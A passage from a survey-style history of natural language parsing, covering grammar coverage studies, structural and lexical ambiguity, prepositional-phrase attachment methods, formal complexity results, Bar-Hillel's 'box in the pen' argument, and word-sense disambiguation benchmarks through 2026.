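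Excluding strings with unknown words makes it possible to examine the rules separately from the size of the dictionary, but it does not show that coverage would have been 57 percent with a complete dictionary. Long strings are more likely to contain an unknown word, so the remaining strings were probably shorter than average, and the grammar did better on short strings. But a larger dictionary would also have fixed many failures among the remaining strings, because the dictionary could list a word without all its uses. For example, it might have "table" as a noun but not as a verb.

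In *Beauty and the Beast*, Baldwin, Beavers and colleagues describe a sentence of familiar words that the grammar failed to parse. It begins "Always exercise gently to begin with, building up gradually" and ends with a reminder that there is never any need to overdo it. To find the cause, they divided the sentence into clauses and changed one thing at a time until the grammar accepted each clause. "Always exercise gently" failed but "Always walk gently" succeeded, so the dictionary lacked an entry for "exercise" as a verb without an object. Further substitutions showed that it also lacked "to begin with", "build up" without an object, and the use of "never" after "there is".

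They diagnosed 1,190 unparsed strings in this way. The percentages below are shares of all the causes they found, and a single string could have several.

| Cause of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing dictionary entry | 41% | "at arm's length" |
| Missing construction | 39% | "a hell of a nice guy" |
| Ungrammatical string | 6% | "issues they fell should be important" |
| Sentence fragment | 4% | "Once a Catholic, always a Catholic" |
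| Error before parsing | 4% | "Whilst" mistaken for a name |
| Parser reached its limits | 4% | Sentences with many joined phrases |
| Stray formatting | 2% | "(a)" at the start of a list item |

Some of these gaps reflect real irregularity. "Tell" can mean "find out" in "Can you tell?" and "How might you tell?", but not in "They might tell", so its dictionary entry has to list the contexts that allow this meaning. However, missing multiword expressions made up only about 8 percent of the causes. Most of the other dictionary gaps were ordinary words whose entries left out a common use.

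Some of the missing constructions were rare or peculiar, but many were everyday patterns that grammar writers had not yet covered or had described too narrowly. One was a noun used as a title before a number, as in "criterion 2". Baldwin and colleagues suggest that linguists overlook such patterns because they rarely occur in the isolated sentences that linguists invent.

Adding the missing constructions would have raised overall coverage by less than their 39 percent share suggests. Baldwin and colleagues estimated the possible gain at 12 percent of the whole sample, but their figures multiply to about 5 percent (0.39 × 0.43 × 0.32). They concluded that the grammar first needed more words, beginning with nouns.

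### Why narrow domains worked

The same grammar usually parsed more than 80 percent of new sentences about scheduling or online shopping. After its writers added the missing vocabulary for 300 items from tourist brochures, it parsed over 90 percent of those items. Sentence length explains part of the difference, since sentences in the scheduling dialogues averaged only about seven words. Narrow domains have other advantages, which the best-known early systems exploited.

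SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd completed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970, took typed instructions and questions about a simulated table with five blocks, three pyramids and a box. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" has two possible structures, depending on whether the pyramid is already on the block. SHRDLU could choose between them by checking where the pyramid was. It had complete information about its simulated world, so it could look up any fact about that world that the user had left out.

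William Woods's LUNAR system answered geologists' questions about the chemical composition of moon rocks. At a conference in 1971, geologists asked it 111 questions, and it answered 78 percent correctly. Woods calculated that the figure would have been 90 percent without minor slips such as errors in the dictionary. The geologists chose their own wording, but they knew what the database contained and asked about that. The system could not have answered even a grammatically simple question about the history of lunar exploration.

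METEO translated Canadian weather forecasts from English into French from 1977 to 2001. Forecasters write in a clipped style, with a small vocabulary and hardly any subordinate clauses, and most of their words have only one relevant meaning. At first, METEO translated about 80 percent of sentences without help and passed the rest to human translators. By the 1990s it was translating around 30 million words a year. It was useful despite its incomplete coverage because it could detect most of the sentences it could not translate.

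These systems avoided several difficulties because their users needed few irregular expressions, most words had one meaning, and the programs could store the relevant facts. But the grammars could not simply be combined into a grammar of English, because each new domain adds meanings and patterns that the other grammars had safely left out. For example, a weather translator can assume that "front" is a weather term only until it also has to handle military news.

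Sentences from narrow domains were also grammatically ambiguous. The English Resource Grammar produced about 100 analyses per sentence for text about scheduling and shopping, compared with 64 per string from the British National Corpus. Baldwin and colleagues thought the lower figure was probably due to gaps in the grammar's dictionary. A word with fewer entries has fewer possible analyses, so filling the gaps would add wrong analyses as well as right ones.

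### Later coverage of the English Resource Grammar

In 2004, Baldwin and colleagues called their result a respectable one for a grammar built for other kinds of text, and argued that much of the missing coverage would be easy to add. Later versions support them. The grammar has grown considerably:

| Version | Dictionary entries | Rules for building phrases |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10,500 | 77 |
| 2014 | 38,000 | 210 |
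| 2018 | 40,000 | 250 |
| 2025 | 44,366 | 298 |

DELPH-IN, an international network of grammar writers, describes some of the steps toward wider coverage in the release notes for its *English Resource Grammar*. In 2006 the developers added about 3,000 nouns and adjectives that were frequent in the British National Corpus. By 2008 the system could also guess an unknown word's grammatical type from its part of speech, so one unfamiliar noun no longer made a parse impossible.

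*Measuring Implemented Grammar Evolution* (Flickinger, 2018) compares the share of sentences for which a person confirmed a correct analysis in the 2014 and 2018 versions of the grammar. The share rose from 80 to 89 percent for Wikipedia articles, from 88 to 93 percent for the *Wall Street Journal* and from 95 to 98 percent for shopping emails. Better rules do not account for the whole increase, because annotators of the earlier version saw only the 500 analyses that a statistical model ranked highest and sometimes missed a correct one.

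One change was a rule for compounds whose first noun is plural, such as "systems analyst" and "weapons production". Earlier versions listed common first nouns one by one. The general rule contributed to the analysis of 1,055 items in the collection, but it also made the grammar accept "flowers garden". Kuno and Oettinger had faced the same kind of choice with their comma rule, and rejected it because it would do more harm than good. Flickinger accepted some overgeneration in return for coverage.

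The grammar's 2023 release covered 93.77 percent of about 100,000 items. *Implementing a theory at scale* (Flickinger, 2024) reported coverage of 95.9 percent for 1,993 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* and 94.7 percent for 14,150 grammatical examples from the *Cambridge Grammar of the English Language*, a standard reference work. According to *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025), the documentation for the 2025 release gives a figure of 94 percent for reasonably well-edited English.

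The 2024 figures count sentences with any parse, so the nearest earlier equivalent is 18 percent, not the 15 percent of 2004. The test sentences also differed. The *Wall Street Journal* sentences came from a section that the developers had already used to check the 2018 version, whereas the 2004 strings were a random sample from unfamiliar texts. Still, the rise from 18 percent to about 95 percent is too large for these differences alone to explain.

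Long sentences remain difficult. The 2024 version parsed at least 96 percent of the newspaper sentences in every length group up to 35 words, but only 58 of the 80 sentences with more than 40 words. Even with 94 percent coverage, the grammar would parse every sentence in only about 29 percent of 20-sentence articles (0.94²⁰), assuming failures occurred independently.

### How strong is the case for precision?

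Hand-written grammars arguably should not be judged by coverage alone. A precise grammar produces far fewer analyses of a sentence than the thousands or millions that parsers learned from treebanks may consider. It is also better for generation, because a loose grammar can produce ungrammatical sentences. And it can explain language learners' mistakes to them. For example, the Spanish grammar rejects "personas famosos", a learner's attempt at "famous people", because the noun is feminine and the adjective masculine.

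Precision is also useful for studying texts. Zamaraeva and Flickinger's team used the English Resource Grammar to compare the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with imitations by six language models from 2023. The journalists used a wider variety of grammatical constructions than any of the models. The grammar also distinguishes "law" as an ordinary noun from "law" followed by a clause, as in "There is a law that...", which a tool that only counted words could not do. The researchers found the second pattern only in the human texts.

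Developers can add a fallback for sentences the grammar does not cover. The 2018 release included an optional mode in which a probabilistic grammar supplies an analysis when the main grammar fails. This is sensible because it gives users an analysis for nearly every sentence, but it weakens the argument from precision, since an analysis from the fallback does not show that a sentence is grammatical.

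The argument from steady growth is more convincing. The English Resource Grammar covers most edited English, so the exceptions are not so numerous that writing such a grammar is impossible. But the work took about thirty years, and later additions tend to apply to fewer sentences. In a treebank of 114,000 sentences, 30 of the grammar's 300 constructions occurred fewer than ten times each. In 2024 the grammar still had no rule for commands such as "Nobody move" or for "The harder the task, the more she relished it", which has the same pattern as "The more, the merrier".

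Progress in other languages has been slower. *The DELPH-IN Grammary* (Bond and Flickinger, 2026) presents 23 grammars of this type for 17 languages, but names only English, German, Japanese, Norwegian and Spanish as having mature grammars with broad coverage. The Spanish grammar had been dormant for at least ten years before its recent revision.

Better coverage also left grammar writers with many analyses of a single sentence, which Kuno and Oettinger had considered the most serious problem. Bender and Emerson (2021) report in *Computational linguistics and grammar engineering* that the 2018 version of the English Resource Grammar produced 21 analyses of "My favorite town criers speak clearly". In 2001 and 2002, Bender used hand-chosen weights to rank the analyses produced by a Japanese grammar. The weights were nearly impossible to maintain because almost any change to the grammar upset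 the rankings. Developers now usually rank analyses with statistical models trained on sentences for which a person has already chosen the right analysis.

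## Structural ambiguity

A sentence of ordinary words, parsed with regular rules, can have several structures, most of which may be absurd. Malouf and Nerbonne recount in *Statistical parsing* that Kuno's team at Harvard tested their parser in 1963 with "Time flies like an arrow" and got four analyses. One was the proverb, another was a statement that insects called time flies are fond of an arrow, and the other two were commands to measure the speed of flies.

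Shorter sentences have the same problem. "The tourist saw museums" can also be read as a noun phrase, meaning museums of a kind called "tourist saw". No purely structural rule can exclude this reading without also excluding "the circular saw blades", which has the same structure.

### Counting the analyses

Prepositional phrases, such as "in the box", show how quickly the analyses multiply. In 1982 Church and Patil, in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, examined the sentence "Put the block in the box on the table". It has two readings: the block may go into a box that is on the table, or a block that is already in the box may go onto the table. Adding "in the kitchen" gives five readings, and a fourth phrase gives 14. The five can be written as groupings of the nouns:

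```
[block [box [table kitchen]]]
[block [[box table] kitchen]]
[[block box] [table kitchen]]
[[block [box table]] kitchen]
[[[block box] table] kitchen]
```

The outermost brackets contain two parts, the thing to move and the place to put it. Each inner pair contains a thing and its location. In the third line, for example, the block that is in the box goes onto the table that is in the kitchen.

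These are all the possible ways to group four items two parts at a time. A structure built by joining two parts at a time is a binary tree, so the sentence has as many readings as there are binary trees over its nouns. Church and Patil called such constructions "every way ambiguous", because the grammar allows every tree. The number of trees for *n* prepositional phrases is the *n*th Catalan number:

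```
Cat(n) = C(2n, n) − C(2n, n − 1)
```

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula works because each tree corresponds to a sequence of *n* opening and *n* closing brackets. A single noun has an empty code. The code for any larger tree is the code for its left part, enclosed in brackets, followed by the code for its right part. The two trees for three nouns become `(())` and `()()`.

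There are C(2n, n) ways to arrange the brackets, but some, such as `())(`, close a bracket before opening it. Reversing every bracket after the first such mistake produces a sequence with *n* − 1 opening brackets and *n* + 1 closing ones. Each sequence of this kind comes from exactly one faulty arrangement, so there are C(2n, n − 1) faulty arrangements to subtract. For two phrases, this leaves 6 − 4 = 2.

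| Prepositional phrases | Analyses |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 42 |
| 6 | 132 |
| 7 | 429 |
| 8 | 1,430 |
| 9 | 4,862 |
| 20 | 6,564,120,420 |

The 1982 paper misprints 429 as 469, but its formula gives 3,432 − 3,003 = 429. A parser that Church and Patil had helped build at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found exactly the predicted number of analyses for sentences with up to nine prepositional phrases, such as "It was the number of products of products".

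Words with more than one part of speech increase the number of possible analyses. In "the daily sales to total with products near profits", "total" can be a noun or a verb. If it is a noun, "to total" is a prepositional phrase like the two after it, and the three phrases have five analyses. If it is a verb, only two prepositional phrases remain, and they have two analyses. That makes seven analyses in all, and adding one more prepositional phrase at the end raises the number to 14 + 5 = 19.

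When ambiguities are independent, their numbers of analyses multiply. If a subject and a predicate each contain three prepositional phrases and a verb clearly separates them, each part has five analyses and the sentence has 5 × 5 = 25. Without that boundary, the number can grow further. "It was the number of products of products of products" has five analyses, but the question "Was the number of products of products of products?" has 14, because nothing marks the end of the subject.

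Sentences about products of products are artificial, but Martin, Church and Patil (1981), in *Preliminary Analysis of a Breadth-First Parsing Algorithm*, also tested the same parser on real questions. The questions came from managers who thought they were consulting a computer about a battery company, but a researcher in the next room was answering them. The parser found 692 analyses of one 20-word request with no unusual constructions, "For each plant give the ratio of 1973 to 1972 figures for each type ...".

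Most of the managers' questions were far less ambiguous. The median number of analyses was four, while the mean was 22.5 and the maximum 958, so a few sentences caused most of the ambiguity. Questions to a naval database, whose users probably had more realistic expectations of computers, averaged 3.3 analyses.

Tighter rules can slow this growth. When Martin and colleagues limited how deeply phrases joined by "and" could nest, their parser found 89 analyses for a list of ten items of the form "actual products". That is well below the 4,862 for nine prepositional phrases, but still far too many to be useful.

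### Chart parsing

A program that built every tree separately would soon have too many to build. A chart parser instead stores each analysis of a stretch of words once and reuses it in every larger analysis that contains it. Martin and colleagues illustrated the method with "They are flying planes", which can describe aircraft or the people operating them.

The parser numbers the positions between words: 0 They 1 are 2 flying 3 planes 4. It looks up the individual words first and then combines neighbouring entries into longer ones. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the main steps are:

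| Positions | Words | Entry | Built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 | flying planes | Noun phrase | Adjective and noun |
| 2–4 | flying planes | Verb phrase | Verb and object |
| 1–4 | are flying planes | Verb phrase | "are" and either entry for 2–4 |
| 0–4 | They are flying planes | Sentence | "They" and the entry for 1–4 |

The entry for positions 1–4 represents two analyses, but the parser needs only one step to combine it with "They". If the sentence were part of a longer one, the parser would not have to analyse "flying planes" again.

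To fill in an entry, the parser tries every position inside the stretch as a dividing point. Each attempt involves a start, an end and a dividing point, so the number of attempts grows with the cube of the sentence's length. A 20-word sentence requires 1,330 attempts and a 40-word sentence requires 10,660, about eight times as many. The work in each attempt depends on the size of the grammar but not on the length of the sentence.

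The finished chart contains all the trees in compressed form. Listing them one by one would still take time proportional to their number, which can be enormous. But a program can often rule out a part that many trees share, and so discard all of those trees at once. The parser took 5.7 seconds to process the request with 692 analyses, on a computer that executed about half a million instructions per second. Its median time for the managers' questions was 0.6 seconds.

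Church and Patil saw that a program could parse a run of prepositional phrases with almost no search, by counting the phrases and looking up the trees in a table prepared in advance. This works because the grammar allows every tree, which also means that the grammar doesn't help in choosing one.

By the early 1980s, finding the trees was manageable, but choosing among them was difficult. Martin and colleagues expected programs' knowledge of meaning would often be too weak for this, so they planned to show users the competing interpretations and ask which was right. They mentioned a commercial system that had confused "me" with ME, the abbreviation for Maine, in "Print for me the sales of stair carpets". Asking the user is reasonable for a database query but impractical for translating a book.

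### Choosing between two attachments

Prepositional-phrase attachment means deciding which earlier word a phrase such as "with the telescope" modifies. In the simplest case, one prepositional phrase follows a verb and its object and modifies one or the other. This leaves only two candidate trees, so researchers could study the choice separately from the search for a full parse.

Psychologists had proposed general preferences based on structure alone. One was to attach a phrase to the nearest possible place, so in "I saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" attaches to "the man". Another was to build the tree with the fewest extra nodes, which in a common version of English grammar attaches the phrase to "saw". *Structural Ambiguity and Lexical Relations* (Hindle and Rooth, 1993) cited a study of written travel enquiries in which neither preference accounted for more than 55 percent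 of the cases.

Small changes in wording can change how readers interpret an ambiguous sentence. Schubert (1986), in *Are There Preference Trade-Offs in Attachment Decisions?*, asked 29 people about pairs of similar sentences. For "Mary talked with a man on her front porch", 26 attached the final phrase to the verb, so that the talking happened on the porch. Only 13 did so when the phrase was "on a park bench".

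Schubert also used such examples against a method that worked backwards through the sentence and accepted the first suitable attachment. Since a ticket can have a destination, that method would attach "to London" to the tickets in "Joe mailed the tickets to London". But 28 of the 29 readers attached it to "mailed". Schubert concluded that a program must compare the possibilities and weigh the preferences against each other. This conclusion does not specify where the weights should come from.

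Hindle and Rooth took their counts from 13 million words of Associated Press news reports. They used a parser that left difficult phrases unattached, and began with cases where the attachment was fairly certain. For example, a phrase after a pronoun usually belongs to the verb, as in "sent them into the city". The program used the counts from these cases to settle some of the uncertain ones, added the results, and repeated this until it could settle no more. It then divided the remaining cases equally between verb and noun.

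For a new sentence, the program compared two probabilities. In "sent more than 100,000 soldiers into Afghanistan", the calculation, before a small adjustment for rare words, was:

```
log2 [ P(into | send) × P(nothing | soldier) / P(into | soldier) ]
= log2 [ 0.049 × 0.800 / 0.0007 ]
≈ 5.8
```

The score includes the middle probability because, if "into" attaches to "sent", no phrase can attach to "soldiers". A positive score means that attachment to the verb is more likely, and a score of 5.8 means that it is about 56 times as likely as attachment to the noun. The program calculated this without a definition of "soldier" or information about where Afghanistan was.

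Hindle and Rooth tested the method on 880 cases. It was right about 80 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for always choosing the noun. The two researchers scored 88 and 85 percent when judging from only the verb, noun and preposition. In the 621 cases where the method calculated that one attachment was at least four times as likely as the other, it was right about 89 percent of the time.

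Text was also a much richer source than a dictionary. The *Collins COBUILD* dictionary, which lists prepositions commonly used with particular words, had relevant information for only 257 of the 880 cases.

Some attachments were hard to judge even with the whole sentence. More than a tenth of the original test sentences seemed problematic to at least one of the researchers. In "We have not signed a settlement agreement with them", it hardly matters whether "with them" attaches to "signed" or to "agreement", because the same people are involved either way. A parser can therefore lose marks for a choice that makes no difference to the meaning.

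### Adding the second noun

In *A Maximum Entropy Model for Prepositional Phrase Attachment* (1994), Ratnaparkhi, Reynar and Roukos at IBM gave their program a fourth word, the noun inside the prepositional phrase. They took examples from the *Wall Street Journal* section of the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences whose structures people had annotated. From "imposed a gradual ban on virtually all uses of asbestos", the program received "imposed", "ban", "on" and "uses". They trained it on 20,801 examples with known answers and tested it on another 3,097.

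The program selected about 200 clues, each time adding the one that seemed likely to improve its predictions most. The first clue was whether the preposition was "of", and a later one was whether "million" and "in" appeared together. Training gave each clue a weight, and the program combined the weights of all the clues present in a new example. It was right 77.7 percent of the time with words alone and 81.6 percent with the addition of classes of similar words, which another program had derived from text.

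Ratnaparkhi and colleagues also tested three experienced treebank annotators on 300 of the newspaper examples. They averaged 88.2 percent accuracy when they saw only the four words and 93.2 percent when they saw the whole sentence, so the rest of the sentence contained useful information that the program never received. The treebank used as the answer key was also imperfect, matching the annotators on only 95.7 percent of the 274 examples where all three agreed after reading the whole sentence.

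A simpler method did better on the same data. In *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model* (1995), Collins and Brooks found that about 95 percent of the four-word combinations in the test had never occurred in the training examples. For each test case, their program looked for the same four words in the training data. If it found no match, it tried every set of three of those words that included the preposition, then every such pair, and finally the preposition alone. It stopped at the first stage with any matches, pooled their counts, and chose the more frequent attachment.

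In "joined the board as a nonexecutive director", for instance, the sets of three are "joined, board, as", "joined, as, director" and "board, as, director". The table shows how often each stage was needed and how well it worked.

| Evidence used | Test cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All four words | 148 | 90.5% |
| Sets of three | 764 | 90.1% |
| Pairs | 1,965 | 82.7% |
| Preposition alone | 216 | 71.8% |
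| No evidence: choose the noun | 4 | 100% |

Overall accuracy was 84.1 percent. It rose to 84.5 percent when Collins and Brooks replaced numbers and names in the data with general labels and removed verb endings. Even combinations that occurred only once or twice were useful, and ignoring those seen fewer than five times reduced accuracy from 84.1 to 81.6 percent.

| Method on the newspaper data | Accuracy |
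|---|---|
| Always choose the noun | 59.0% |
| Choose the usual attachment for the preposition | 72.2% |
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues, words alone | 77.7% |
| Ratnaparkhi and colleagues, words and classes | 81.6% |
| Collins and Brooks | 84.5% |
| Experts, four words (300 cases) | 88.2% |
| Experts, whole sentence (300 cases) | 93.2% |

Counting words thus closed most of the gap in accuracy between a simple guess and a person with the same information. But the test was easier than real parsing in at least two ways.

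The test had only one prepositional phrase per example, whereas many sentences have several. In 1997 Merlo, Crocker and Berthouzoz, in *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, extended the method of Collins and Brooks to two and three phrases after the object:

| Phrases | Possible structures | Most common structure | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 61.2% | 84.3% |
| 2 | 5 | 29.8% | 69.6% |
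| 3 | 14 | 18.5% | 43.6% |

The number of possible structures follows the Catalan series as phrases are added, and an answer counts as correct only if every phrase is in the right place. If each phrase had an independent 84.3 percent chance of being placed correctly, the program would have scored about 60 percent on sentences with three phrases. Its actual score was lower, which suggests that later phrases are harder to place, partly because examples with three phrases are rare. Merlo and colleagues had only 94 such examples in their test, so this evidence is limited.

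The standard test also gave programs the two attachments to compare. *Prepositional Phrase Attachment without Oracles* (Atterer and Schütze, 2007) tested a statistical parser on the full sentences that the newspaper examples came from. The parser chose the correct attachment 84.1 percent of the time when it recognized the ambiguity. Counting the ambiguities it missed as errors lowered its score to 80.0 percent.

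### Formal complexity

Another possible explanation for the failure of early parsers is that human languages need grammars that no program can process efficiently. If so, better dictionaries and word counts would not have been enough. Several theorems seem to support this idea.

In the early 1960s, mathematicians proved that no program can decide, for every context-free grammar, whether the grammar is ambiguous. The proof uses a puzzle that no program can solve in general. Each tile in the puzzle has one string of letters on top and another below, and the goal is to find a sequence of tiles, with repeats allowed, whose top and bottom rows spell the same string. For any set of tiles, there is a grammar that produces the top and bottom rows of every sequence as separate strings, each with a record of the tiles used. Some string has two parse trees exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so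 a general test for ambiguity would also solve the puzzle.

This theorem concerns all the strings that a grammar can produce, usually an infinite number, so it has little to do with parsing a single sentence. A chart parser can always determine whether a given sentence has more than one tree. The telescope sentence is enough to show that a grammar of English is ambiguous, without a general test.

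A different theorem shows that context-free rules are too weak for at least one language. In 1985 the computational linguist Stuart Shieber published a proof based on Swiss German subordinate clauses such as this one, which means "that we helped Hans paint the house":

```
das    mer   em Hans   es huus     hälfed   aastriiche
that   we    Hans      the house   helped   paint
             (1)       (2)         (1)      (2)
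```

The verb for "help" requires a dative object (*em Hans*), and the verb for "paint" requires an accusative one (*es huus*). Lines drawn from each object to its verb would cross. Context-free rules can match any number of pairs nested like brackets, in the order 1 2 2 1, but they can't match an unlimited number of crossing pairs.

Shieber considered Swiss German clauses with any number of accusative objects, then any number of dative objects, then the verbs that take accusatives, then the verbs that take datives. Such a clause is grammatical only if the number of each kind of object equals the number of verbs that take it, which gives the pattern aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. No context-free grammar can produce exactly the strings with this pattern. If Swiss German were context-free, this set of clauses would be too, so Swiss German is not context-free.

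The proof assumes that Swiss German grammar sets no limit on the number of verbs in such a clause. This assumption is standard in linguistics, but people rarely use more than a few, and a context-free grammar could list the short patterns separately. Slightly more powerful formalisms, such as tree-adjoining grammar, handle the crossing pattern directly, and their parsing time still grows only as a fixed power of sentence length. The early systems had trouble even with English sentences whose structures context-free rules can describe.

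Parsing appears harder with even richer formalisms. Many grammars add features such as number, gender and case to their categories and require them to agree. In the 1980s Robert Berwick and others proved that parsing with several of these formalisms is NP-hard, meaning the worst cases are at least as hard as a large family of problems believed to require exponential time. Without suitable restrictions, some formalisms have no parsing method that is guaranteed to finish.

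A typical proof that parsing is hard turns a logic puzzle into a sentence. Each word can be read as either "true" or "false", and agreement forces all occurrences of a word to have the same value. The sentence is grammatical only if some choice of values solves the puzzle, so a parser may have to try a vast number of combinations. Ordinary sentences contain ambiguous words and agreement, but not such long chains of dependent choices.

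Working parsers seldom came close to such worst cases. The grammar that found 692 analyses was modelled on lexical-functional grammar, one of the formalisms with an NP-hardness result, yet it handled most of the managers' questions in under a second. Very few of the failures that Baldwin and colleagues diagnosed in the English Resource Grammar were caused by limits on the parser's resources. Speed did sometimes matter, as a faster parser for Spanish showed, but better engineering was enough to produce that gain.

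The attachment experiments are stronger evidence that complexity was not the main barrier. For each decision, Collins and Brooks gave their program one prepositional phrase and the two places it could attach. The program had no search to do, but it still chose wrongly about 15 percent of the time.

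## Word meaning and world knowledge

A word is lexically ambiguous if it has more than one meaning or part of speech. Choosing the right meaning, like choosing between the parse trees for the telescope sentence, can depend on facts that the text does not state. Bar-Hillel's 1960 case against fully automatic translation centred on lexically ambiguous words.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, imagined a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen", and John is very happy. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any competent reader picks the enclosure, but he claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to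 do so. His argument has five premises:

1. A translator must choose the right meaning of "pen", because other languages use different words for the two.
2. Readers choose it by knowing the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens.
3. The surrounding words do not state these sizes, so a program that lacks them gains nothing by looking at more of the text.
4. A program with the facts for every such sentence would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea Bar-Hillel called "utterly chimerical".
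5. People's knowledge has no limit, because they infer new facts as they need them. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might be able to make the inferences a person makes, but he complained that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it infer the right things at the right moment, as people do.

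The claim about surrounding words was aimed at Warren Weaver, whose memorandum *Translation* (1949) started much of the early research. Weaver asked readers to imagine a page behind a mask with a hole one word wide. Through the hole, "fast" could mean "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole were widened to show N words on either side, a large enough N would settle the meaning. For Weaver, the practical question was how small N could be. He thought it might be zero in a mathematics paper, where nearly every word has one meaning, and larger in sociology.

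Weaver saw that a program could not store every possible phrase. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words, a word and the five words on either side of it can form 2,000¹¹ sequences, or about 2 × 10³⁶. He still expected someone to find a reasonable way of using the nearby words to work out a word's meaning. In 1950 Abraham Kaplan tested the idea on seven translators and found that two words on either side of an ambiguous word helped them about as much as the whole sentence.

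Kaplan's translators were people, however, and Bar-Hillel replied that Weaver's argument was valid only for intelligent readers. He supported this with a second example. A program that uses related words as clues would correctly read "pen" as a writing tool in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would wrongly do the same in "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain the same words, so no method that ignores word order can tell them apart.

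This pair is a better example than the toy box. "Little" and "toy" often occur in texts about small children, as "playpen" does, so a program might use these associations to interpret "pen" as an enclosure without any information about size, even if people rely on size.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and he accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they occurred sometimes, a system that claimed to match a qualified translator would still need a human editor. This does not quite follow from his own definition of quality. He explained elsewhere that he meant the output of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and that he was "comparing averages only". A program could fail on a few sentences about pens and still equal that average if it made fewer mistakes on other sentences.

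Bar-Hillel had another reason to think the last errors would be hard to remove. A 20-word Russian sentence might allow tens of thousands of combinations of English words. If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three choices each, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain, but a program that guessed among them would get the whole sentence right only once in 81 attempts. Bar-Hillel used the term "80% fallacy" for the belief that little effort remained at this point. He expected the last 20 percent to take many times the effort of the first 80, and a few percent to be impossible.

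### Writing the knowledge down

Some researchers tried to build what Bar-Hillel had dismissed. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson at Yale University proposed giving programs scripts, or outlines of familiar events. Their best-known script describes a restaurant visit in which a customer enters, orders, eats, pays and leaves. If a story says only that John ordered lobster, paid and left, a program can use the script to infer that he ate the lobster.

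Scripts could supply facts that a text left out, but someone had to write each script, and the program had to recognise when to use it. Gerald DeJong's FRUMP, a program from the late 1970s, used several dozen simplified scripts to summarise news stories on subjects such as earthquakes. It could skip words it did not know, but it could not summarise a story that no script covered. In an often-repeated example, it misread a report that the Pope's death had shaken the world as a report of an earthquake.

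In the 1980s, knowledge-based machine translation systems used large ontologies, which are organised catalogues of things and the relations between them, in a similar role (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *The Box is in the Pen*). The most ambitious attempt was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in Texas in 1984 and whose name comes from "encyclopedia". Its staff wrote facts and rules in a formal logic, mostly ones too obvious for a printed encyclopedia, and a reasoning program drew conclusions from them. Because the program could infer facts such as "fewer than nine chairs", nobody had to enter them separately, and Cyc thus addressed both of Bar-Hillel's objections to an encyclopedia.

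In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules. By 2017, after more than 1,000 person-years of work, Cyc contained about 24.5 million rules and other assertions. That is about a hundred times his estimate, though the two figures do not count quite the same things. Lenat had hoped that by the mid-1990s Cyc would have enough knowledge to learn most of the rest by reading. Cyc found commercial uses, such as answering queries about medical records. But it could never read ordinary text in general, so Bar-Hillel's pessimism about encyclopedias written by hand has held up well.

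### Learning senses from examples

A less ambitious approach does without world knowledge and picks the sense of each ambiguous word from those listed in a dictionary. In this task, called word-sense disambiguation, a program learns which nearby words go with which sense, which is close to what Weaver had in mind.

The method can work very well when a word's senses are very different. In 1995 David Yarowsky started with a few reliable clues for a word such as "plant". The word "life" nearby suggested the living thing, and "manufacturing" suggested the factory. His program labelled the sentences that contained these clues, learned further clues from them, and repeated the process. He also assumed that a word usually keeps one sense throughout a text. The program reached about 96 percent accuracy on a dozen words with two clearly different senses, using hardly any hand-labelled examples.

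Ordinary text is harder because the senses in a full dictionary are often close in meaning. The standard tests use WordNet, an electronic dictionary from Princeton University, which lists 17 senses of the noun "field". In a sentence about a church standing amid the fields, a program must decide whether "fields" means enclosed farmland or open plains. WordNet also has separate senses of "however" for conceding a point and for drawing a contrast.

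The usual baseline is a program that ignores context and always picks a word's most frequent sense. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman et al., 2026) puts its accuracy at 61.6 percent on a test of 4,861 ambiguous words in context. Some early translation groups proposed much the same method, printing the most frequent translation of any word their programs could not resolve. Bar-Hillel objected that the output would be smooth enough to hide its errors from the reader.

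From about 2019, neural networks trained on labelled examples and dictionary definitions reached about 80 percent and then seemed to stop improving, partly because of errors in the answer key. Philippov and colleagues started from a version of the test that other researchers had already corrected. They had three professional lexicographers review 363 suspicious labels, and changed a label only when at least two of them agreed on another sense. They replaced 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no clear answer. The table shows how the same predictions score against the original and the final labels.

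| System | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent sense | 58.9% | 61.6% |
| BEM, a trained network from 2020 | 76.6% | 79.7% |
| ConSeC, a trained network from 2021 | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 94.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 95.6% |

The last three are large language models from 2026, and the differences between them are too small to be reliable. The corrections may favour GPT-5.5, since the lexicographers reviewed only labels that differed from its answers in most of its test runs. But the score of Claude Fable 5, which came out after those labels were selected, rose nearly as much with the corrections. Bad labels in the training data also hurt the older networks' performance. When Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel the training examples, the same BEM design improved from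 77.2 to 83.3 percent on a test whose labels GPT-5.5 had not altered.

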